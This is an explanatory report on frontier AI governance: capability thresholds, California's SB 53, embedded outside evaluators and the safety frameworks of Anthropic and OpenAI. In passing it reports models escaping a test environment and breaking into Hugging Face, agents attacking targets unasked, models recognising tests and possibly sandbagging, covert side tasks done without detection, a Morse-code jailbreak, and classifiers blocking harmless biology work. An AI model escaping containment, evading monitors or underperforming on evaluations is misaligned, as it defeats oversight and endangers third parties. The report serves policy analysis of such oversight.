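# Regulating frontier AI developers through capability-linked safety rules, permanent outside evaluators and a power to block release

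## Who decides when an AI model is released

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include systems no more than a year behind the best. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models. In most places, the company that trained a model decides alone when to release it to the public. Some proposals to change this would tie safety requirements to what a model can do, with stricter requirements for more dangerous abilities. Others would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. The most far-reaching would let someone else, usually a government, block a release.

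All of them stem from a worry about harm to people who had no part in the decision. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, whose enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The causes it lists include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model that evades its developer's control. A developer has its own reasons to avoid such an incident, but it also has reasons to release quickly, because it has competitors and every week of testing delays income.

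### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model. They first gather and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, the developer shows the model worked examples, rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones, alternating this with testing until the results are acceptable. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as web access or a filter that catches harmful requests, before putting it to use. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

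These steps overlap and continue after release. Developers keep adjusting a model while people are using it, so an evaluation may describe a version that is no longer in use. Most companies keep the model on their own computers and let customers reach it through a website or a programming interface, so they can switch it off. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded the weights, an order to withdraw the model can't retrieve their copies.

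Companies usually use a model internally before releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this as running a system exclusively within the organization that developed it. Staff may use the model to write code or analyze experiments, often with fewer restrictions than customers will have. Companies commonly keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own researchers. An internal model may also have permission to change the company's code or start new training runs. Such a model can do damage without being released. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts how OpenAI models that the public never had access to escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into a database at another company, Hugging Face.

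Under California's SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for evaluation doesn't count. A duty that starts at deployment therefore doesn't cover internal use before release unless the law addresses it separately, as SB 53 partly does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review by people who answer to OpenAI before it moves from one stage to the next.

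### What an evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful. In the simplest kind, evaluators give the model a set of questions or tasks and score its answers. From a high score in virology or hacking, the developer learns that misuse is possible and that the model may need safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests.

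An uplift study compares how well people carry out a task with and without the model. It tries to measure directly whether the model would make anyone more dangerous, which a high score doesn't establish. The comparison matters because a novice can already make some progress with a search engine and a textbook. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold for biological and similar weapons, which requires "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, and faults it for giving no figure for "material." If 10 novices in 100 complete a difficult step without the model and 16 in 100 complete it with the model, the model has helped, but under that wording the company decides whether it has helped enough to cross the threshold.

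The answer also depends on who the novices are and what they have to do. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people acting alone gain mostly information and troubleshooting help but are still held back by their lack of laboratory skill, while an organized group can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into practical capacity. Existing studies range from written tests to laboratory work, and the paper warns against comparing their estimates directly. Two companies could report different levels of uplift for equally dangerous models because they ran different studies.

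Evaluators also distinguish a capability, what a model can do, from a propensity, what it tends to do. A model that declines to explain how to build a bomb may still be able to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that was discovered only after release. Testers who get a model to do something dangerous have shown that it can, but a failed attempt does not show that it cannot, because the testers may have lacked time or the right technique. The Singapore document states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

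Companies have already had to make release decisions based on inconclusive tests. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in making biological weapons. Testing has since become harder, partly because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently. This makes the burden of proof unusually important, because weak tests favor release if a regulator must show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, but favor delay if the developer must show that it is safe.

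### Who a rule covers and what it requires

Laws on frontier AI use coverage thresholds to determine which developers or models a rule applies to, and capability thresholds to determine when a particular safety measure is required.

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers," companies that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue take on heavier duties. Neither the operation count nor the revenue establishes that a model is dangerous. The operation count determines whether the law covers a developer, while a capability threshold would determine what a covered developer must do. For example, if a model gave a novice real help in making a pathogen, its developer might have to secure the model's weights against theft or block certain requests before release.

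California's statute sets only the coverage threshold. Large developers choose their own capability thresholds and must describe them in a published safety framework, which is a written policy on managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI applied one of its own thresholds in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* reports the company's conclusion that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding required stronger safeguards. OpenAI based it on evaluations, which a count of training operations could not have replaced.

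Legislators still have good reasons to start from computing power, or "compute." *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, that a developer can estimate it before building the model, and that data center operators may be able to check the figure. A company can therefore find out in advance whether the law applies to it. A model's capabilities, by contrast, become clear only after it has been built and put through expensive tests, and experts dispute what the results mean. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that little is lost if a compute threshold wrongly covers a harmless model and the developer only has to register with the government, but that rules restricting release need much more care.

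Compute, though, is a poor measure of danger, and it has been getting worse. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, including coding. Better post-training made this possible. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, while newer methods could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so compute may still matter, but GPT-5 shows that a newer, more capable model can rank below an older one on the measure the law uses.

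Developers can also make a model more capable after the training that counts toward a threshold, by letting it compute for longer while it works on an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on computing at the time of use. A fixed threshold also covers more models as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Only three models were above that threshold in May 2026, according to Epoch estimates cited in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Even if the forecast proves too high, a threshold meant for frontier models will eventually cover models well behind the frontier.

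The California report concludes that if a law uses training compute at all, compute may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. That seems right, but it leaves the harder task of defining the capability thresholds that come afterwards, on which companies disagree. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity without crossing Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's wording depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm to expect. Outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed either threshold because companies often rely on private tests.

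### Four questions about any arrangement

Four questions bring out the differences between one system of oversight and another.

- What triggers a duty? It may be the start of a large training run, a test result, internal use, a planned release or an accident.
- Who checks? The developer may check itself, hire an evaluator, or face one whom a government has licensed or employs.
- Who may overrule the developer? This includes the evidence that person needs, and who can review the refusal if the developer contests it.
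- What is the default rule? If nobody acts, either the developer may release the model or the model must wait.

California's SB 53 applies to large developers based on their compute and revenue, and requires them to publish a report when they release a new model. The developer assesses the risks itself and must state in the report how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require it to use any. The developer may publish the report on the same day as the model, and no official can block the release under the statute, so release is the default.

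The default rule, which determines what happens if an agency has not yet decided, can matter more than the agency's formal power to block a release. The agency may be short of staff, or still waiting for test results, when the launch date arrives. If the developer can release the model unless the agency objects, the delay lets the model out. A rule requiring approval first makes the developer wait, as drug companies must before selling a new medicine in the United States, but a slow agency can then hold back a useful and harmless product.

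### Looking, publishing and blocking

Announcements about "independent oversight" often don't distinguish between an evaluator's access to a model, its right to publish findings and its power to block release. An evaluator can have any one of these without the others.

Access means being able to examine the model, and perhaps the company's records and staff. Private contracts usually govern access, and Brundage and colleagues point out that the developer can substantially influence an assessment's timing and scope. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives an example from 2026. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release. It received four, and narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often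 needs 20 business days or more.

Apollo Research, one of four organizations that began working inside OpenAI in November 2026, has a qualified right to publish its findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An unfavorable report could embarrass OpenAI, alarm its customers or prompt legislators to act. A company may well give way to such pressure, but under these terms OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

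Only a power to block, the legal authority to prevent, suspend or reverse a release against the developer's wishes, takes the release decision away from the developer. The US government came close to exercising such a power on June 12, 2026, when, according to CSIS, it used an export-control directive to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, but they don't establish whether a model is safe enough for anyone to use.

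Regulators can struggle to use their authority if they lack access to developers' systems. Kwon and Casper describe a federal bill that would let officials demand a developer's code, data and model weights. But officials would first have to know which company to investigate, and outsiders have no sign that a system exists if its developer uses it only internally.

### Voluntary cooperation and regulation

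A developer that cooperates voluntarily can narrow the terms or withdraw, subject to any contract it has signed and to public opinion. Under regulation, it can still lobby to change a rule or challenge it in court, but it can't exempt itself from the rule.

OpenAI's evaluator program shows how much discretion voluntary commitments leave to developers. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access," but nobody outside the company could hold it to that promise, and the program that followed in November was narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI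 replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Regulation can still leave safety rules to the developer. Under California's SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must have a framework and follow the one it publishes. Developers can also voluntarily give outside evaluators more access than the law requires. OpenAI's evaluators may examine unreleased models and training data, while California doesn't require developers to give outside evaluators any access.

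## Safety requirements that companies set for themselves

Developers wrote their own safety frameworks before any law, including California's, required them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic has now issued nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. These revisions show how a company changes its own rules when they become hard to follow.

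### The original promise to pause

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated capability level, such as enough biological skill to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 required stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) says it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

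The scheme got its force from Anthropic's commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this commitment.

Anthropic first moved up a level in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model covers uplift trials, long virology tasks and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of a model. The tests didn't establish that Opus 4 had crossed the biology threshold, but Anthropic couldn't rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. The most important were classifiers, separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build them.

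The policy worked as intended here, with doubt counting in favor of caution. In the same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the security half of ASL-3 so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around the classifiers, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it.

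### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and ended the company's unilateral commitment to pause. The policy now has a table that gives two lists of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the second, which is generally more demanding, covers what it thinks every frontier developer should do. In the July text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes of the safeguards on the second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

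Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic admits this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

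It also gives more practical reasons. A single company may be unable to build the safeguards that the higher levels called for. RAND, an American research organization, described its top security standard for model weights, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible." The thresholds also had not led anyone else to act. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would send a clear signal to governments and competitors, but its test results were too ambiguous to provide one, and American policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

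An appendix keeps part of the pause commitment for models that Anthropic calls "highly capable," meaning they could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case that most worries people about AI. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

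The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the dropped commitment among reasons to doubt Anthropic. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively from the frontier than from behind it. He also listed safety measures it had taken at a commercial cost, such as biology safeguards strict enough that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

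Those examples are decent evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety. They don't show what it would do if safety meant falling behind. The 2023 promise was valuable because Anthropic committed in advance to what it would do in that situation.

### One biology threshold, from wording to safeguard

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently holds back the development of new weapons. The difficult judgements are now about whether models reach CB-2.

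According to the footnotes, the weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The people using the model might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs. The model must replace a type of specialist so rare that there are perhaps a few hundred in the world, and its effect is compared with what such a team could do using only the best AI of 2023.

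Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. The older text, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams." Anthropic called the change a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist looks like a stricter threshold than helping a competent team. The difference mattered in June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5. The company believed that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place, but judged that it fell short of CB-2.

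Anthropic tests for CB-2 largely by watching people work with the model. In the tests described in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defense developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They scored that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer). No one gave it a 4. The biologists' median score was 2, for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

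In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop fungus. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes, since the model supplied most of the expertise the generalists lacked. But the task was defensive, and the threshold refers to a much rarer kind of specialist.

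Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached CB-2, based on what the model did badly. It rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and gave optimistic plans until someone challenged them. Some of its dose figures were guesses, and users without the right background tended to carry its errors forward. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about the new model by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The new model differed only modestly and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

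Mythos 5.2, released in November, did better. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from two further exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found frequent lapses of judgement, such as treating a minor variation on existing work as new. It again decided that the model fell short.

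Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. Anthropic has described a dangerous model with some care, but it hasn't published a score on these exercises that would count as crossing CB-2. If it announced before testing that a feasibility score of 6, for example, would be enough, outsiders could compare the decision with the result. Without a set score, Anthropic could judge each new model to be slightly better than the last but still slightly short of CB-2.

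Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting the most worrying threats early. Anthropic has already widened the protections. It releases its strongest model as Fable, which is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted organizations. When someone asks Fable 5.2 for help with most kinds of biology research, a classifier blocks the request and an older model answers instead. A finding that the model had reached CB-2 might therefore change little for users.

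Anthropic can also loosen these safeguards on its own. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because the classifiers were stopping too much harmless work. It kept blocking fields such as virology and toxicology. Biology blocks fell by roughly another 40% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the ones they replaced. That may well be true, because blocking harmless questions doesn't make anyone safer, but the policy didn't require anyone outside the company to agree.

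Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They approve the company's regular risk reports and the release plans that depend on those reports, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in governing the company. The board's and the trust's approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are creating the danger anyway.

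Outside testers provide evidence for these decisions but do not make them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release, under an unpaid agreement. It examined whether the model would speed up AI research and said it was not trying to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

### Why tests can misjudge a model near a threshold

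Developers used to be able to argue that a model was unlikely to help anyone make a weapon if it failed a biology quiz. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described in January 2025 how that argument was becoming harder to make. Researchers had released a set of biology tests called LAB-Bench in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the about 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

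A high score is much harder to interpret than a low one. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts average about 0.22, but the specialists who worked with it caught it making order-of-magnitude errors. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity." Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials should be more informative, but a large one that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

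Some tests may not measure the danger. In one that Anthropic uses for CB-1, a model designs DNA fragments that could be assembled into a virus and that would evade the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic suspects that the automatic grader rejects some designs that would work and accepts others that wouldn't, and plans to stop using the test.

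Testers can also fail to bring out what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that declines to answer scores as though it didn't know. Anthropic tries to avoid this by testing a helpful-only version, but even that version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or did poorly on dual-use biology tasks.

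Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. A model might also do badly on an evaluation on purpose. Anthropic's monitoring found no instance of this in Mythos 5.1, but the company also reports that the model was among the best it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

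Putting a number in the threshold helps only partly, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. It can be met if AI doubles the company's rate of progress. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 reruns of the calculation gave 2 or more. Anthropic judged that the model didn't cross the threshold, but Mowshowitz replied that the company's own figures couldn't be used to rule this out. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had determined the threshold was met, because the wording covers expected as well as observed progress. It attributed this to future models and its overall pace rather than to current models.

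Anthropic had also rewritten that threshold twice, in April and July. Still, outsiders could see from the number how close the decision was and dispute it using the company's own evidence. They have much less evidence with which to dispute the biology decisions.

### OpenAI's pauses and Google DeepMind's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, so OpenAI may have to interrupt training if it finds that an unfinished model has reached that level.

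On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity abilities. Weeks earlier, its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both developments as reasons to slow down. The company paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

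Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI now uses automated monitors to watch what models do with software tools, and aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If an alert suggests a serious security violation and staff can't rule one out within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

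In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. During the pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI said it aspires to make these documents safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that developers of aircraft and nuclear plants prepare.

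By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and reviews between the stages of research, internal use and release. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models try to break out of the containment, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee is further removed from management than Anthropic's two decision-makers, but OpenAI doesn't promise in its description that every decision will reach the committee.

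Both pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, which is evidence that companies will sometimes slow down voluntarily. But each pause came after a security failure, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. It defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching them. In the February 2025 version, the company said its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's framework likewise allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. Once Anthropic adopted version 3 of its policy, all three companies' rules allowed them to do less if a competitor did less.

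### Holding back Mythos Preview

A developer can also be more cautious than its policy requires. According to Amodei, Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make one generally available until June. The models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to use them first. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. The program, called Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organizations and grew to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries by early June.

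Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass risky requests to an older model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports the company's evidence that the classifiers were ready, which was that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards for every kind of risky request. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead because of the delay.

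This decision did not follow from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's four thresholds cover known weapons, new weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. None covers cybersecurity, so cybersecurity risk would not have triggered a threshold if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in February. The company used its own judgement to decide whether to wait, who would get early access and when the wait would end. The partners had months to repair their systems before similar abilities became widely available. Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, said "they want that flag in the ground" and thought competition was part of the reason for the June release.

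### Whether companies keep their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments made to the US government in 2023. They broke each commitment into criteria and looked for public evidence that the company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Because the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, a firm with good security that it never described would also score zero. Low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders could not confirm compliance than that companies broke their promises.

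Companies can see more of their own conduct than outsiders can. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. Besides the missing test techniques, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic said that the extra days had improved the tests and that the lapse posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months. The current policy adds a review about once a year by an outside party, who will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but will not assess the substance of its decisions.

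## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before September 2026, an outside evaluator usually did a single job for a frontier developer, such as testing a nearly finished model for a week or two or commenting on a risk report the company had already written. It saw little of how the company trained its models or how staff made decisions. On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer keep a team of outside evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic, which he runs, gave one team such access within five weeks. OpenAI promised the same access but signed much narrower agreements.

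### The September pledges

Amodei's essay mainly called for companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the essay was published, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

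Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes, meaning whether these produce AI that does what its developers intend.
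2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to make other companies match that commitment. He considered that step the key to verifying the others. If several companies agreed to slow down, an evaluator working inside each one could confirm to the rest that it was doing so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should voluntarily set common standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass.

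Amodei made a stronger promise on access and publication than on release. Nolan reports that evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic did not offer to give up the release decision. Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to make their models safe and "for third party evaluators to confirm this." On its own, that phrase could mean that a model waits for an evaluator's approval, but the job he described is to verify, report and help assess.

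Sam Altman replied on X the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

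### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the tasks as testing and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and checking their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers.

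On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent." The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions: the evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept any payment that depends on its findings.

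Accenture doesn't appear to meet the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture also earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, so its own sales could suffer if Faculty concluded that an Anthropic model was unsafe.

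Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations. The letter doesn't forbid this, because it objects only to payment that depends on the findings. But a contractor who hopes to keep a client may soften a report even if its payment doesn't depend on what it finds. Anthropic defends paying directly for now by citing the "importance and urgency" of the work. It says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that until such a system exists it will try different evaluators under different funding arrangements. It also says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, whoever evaluates them.

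In October, Anthropic published its own conditions for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that they must not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could do a great deal of business with Anthropic without depending on it, so it could meet Anthropic's conditions but not the open letter's. The letter's conditions seem better, because a consultancy can have a strong interest in keeping a profitable client even if it would survive losing it.

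### METR moves into Anthropic

The second evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that had already tested several of Anthropic's models. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its risk-assessment teams.

The two sides had first disagreed over what METR could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published proposals calling for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

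Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Middle-level evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those at the top level also get access similar to an employee's. SecureBio is at the lowest level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

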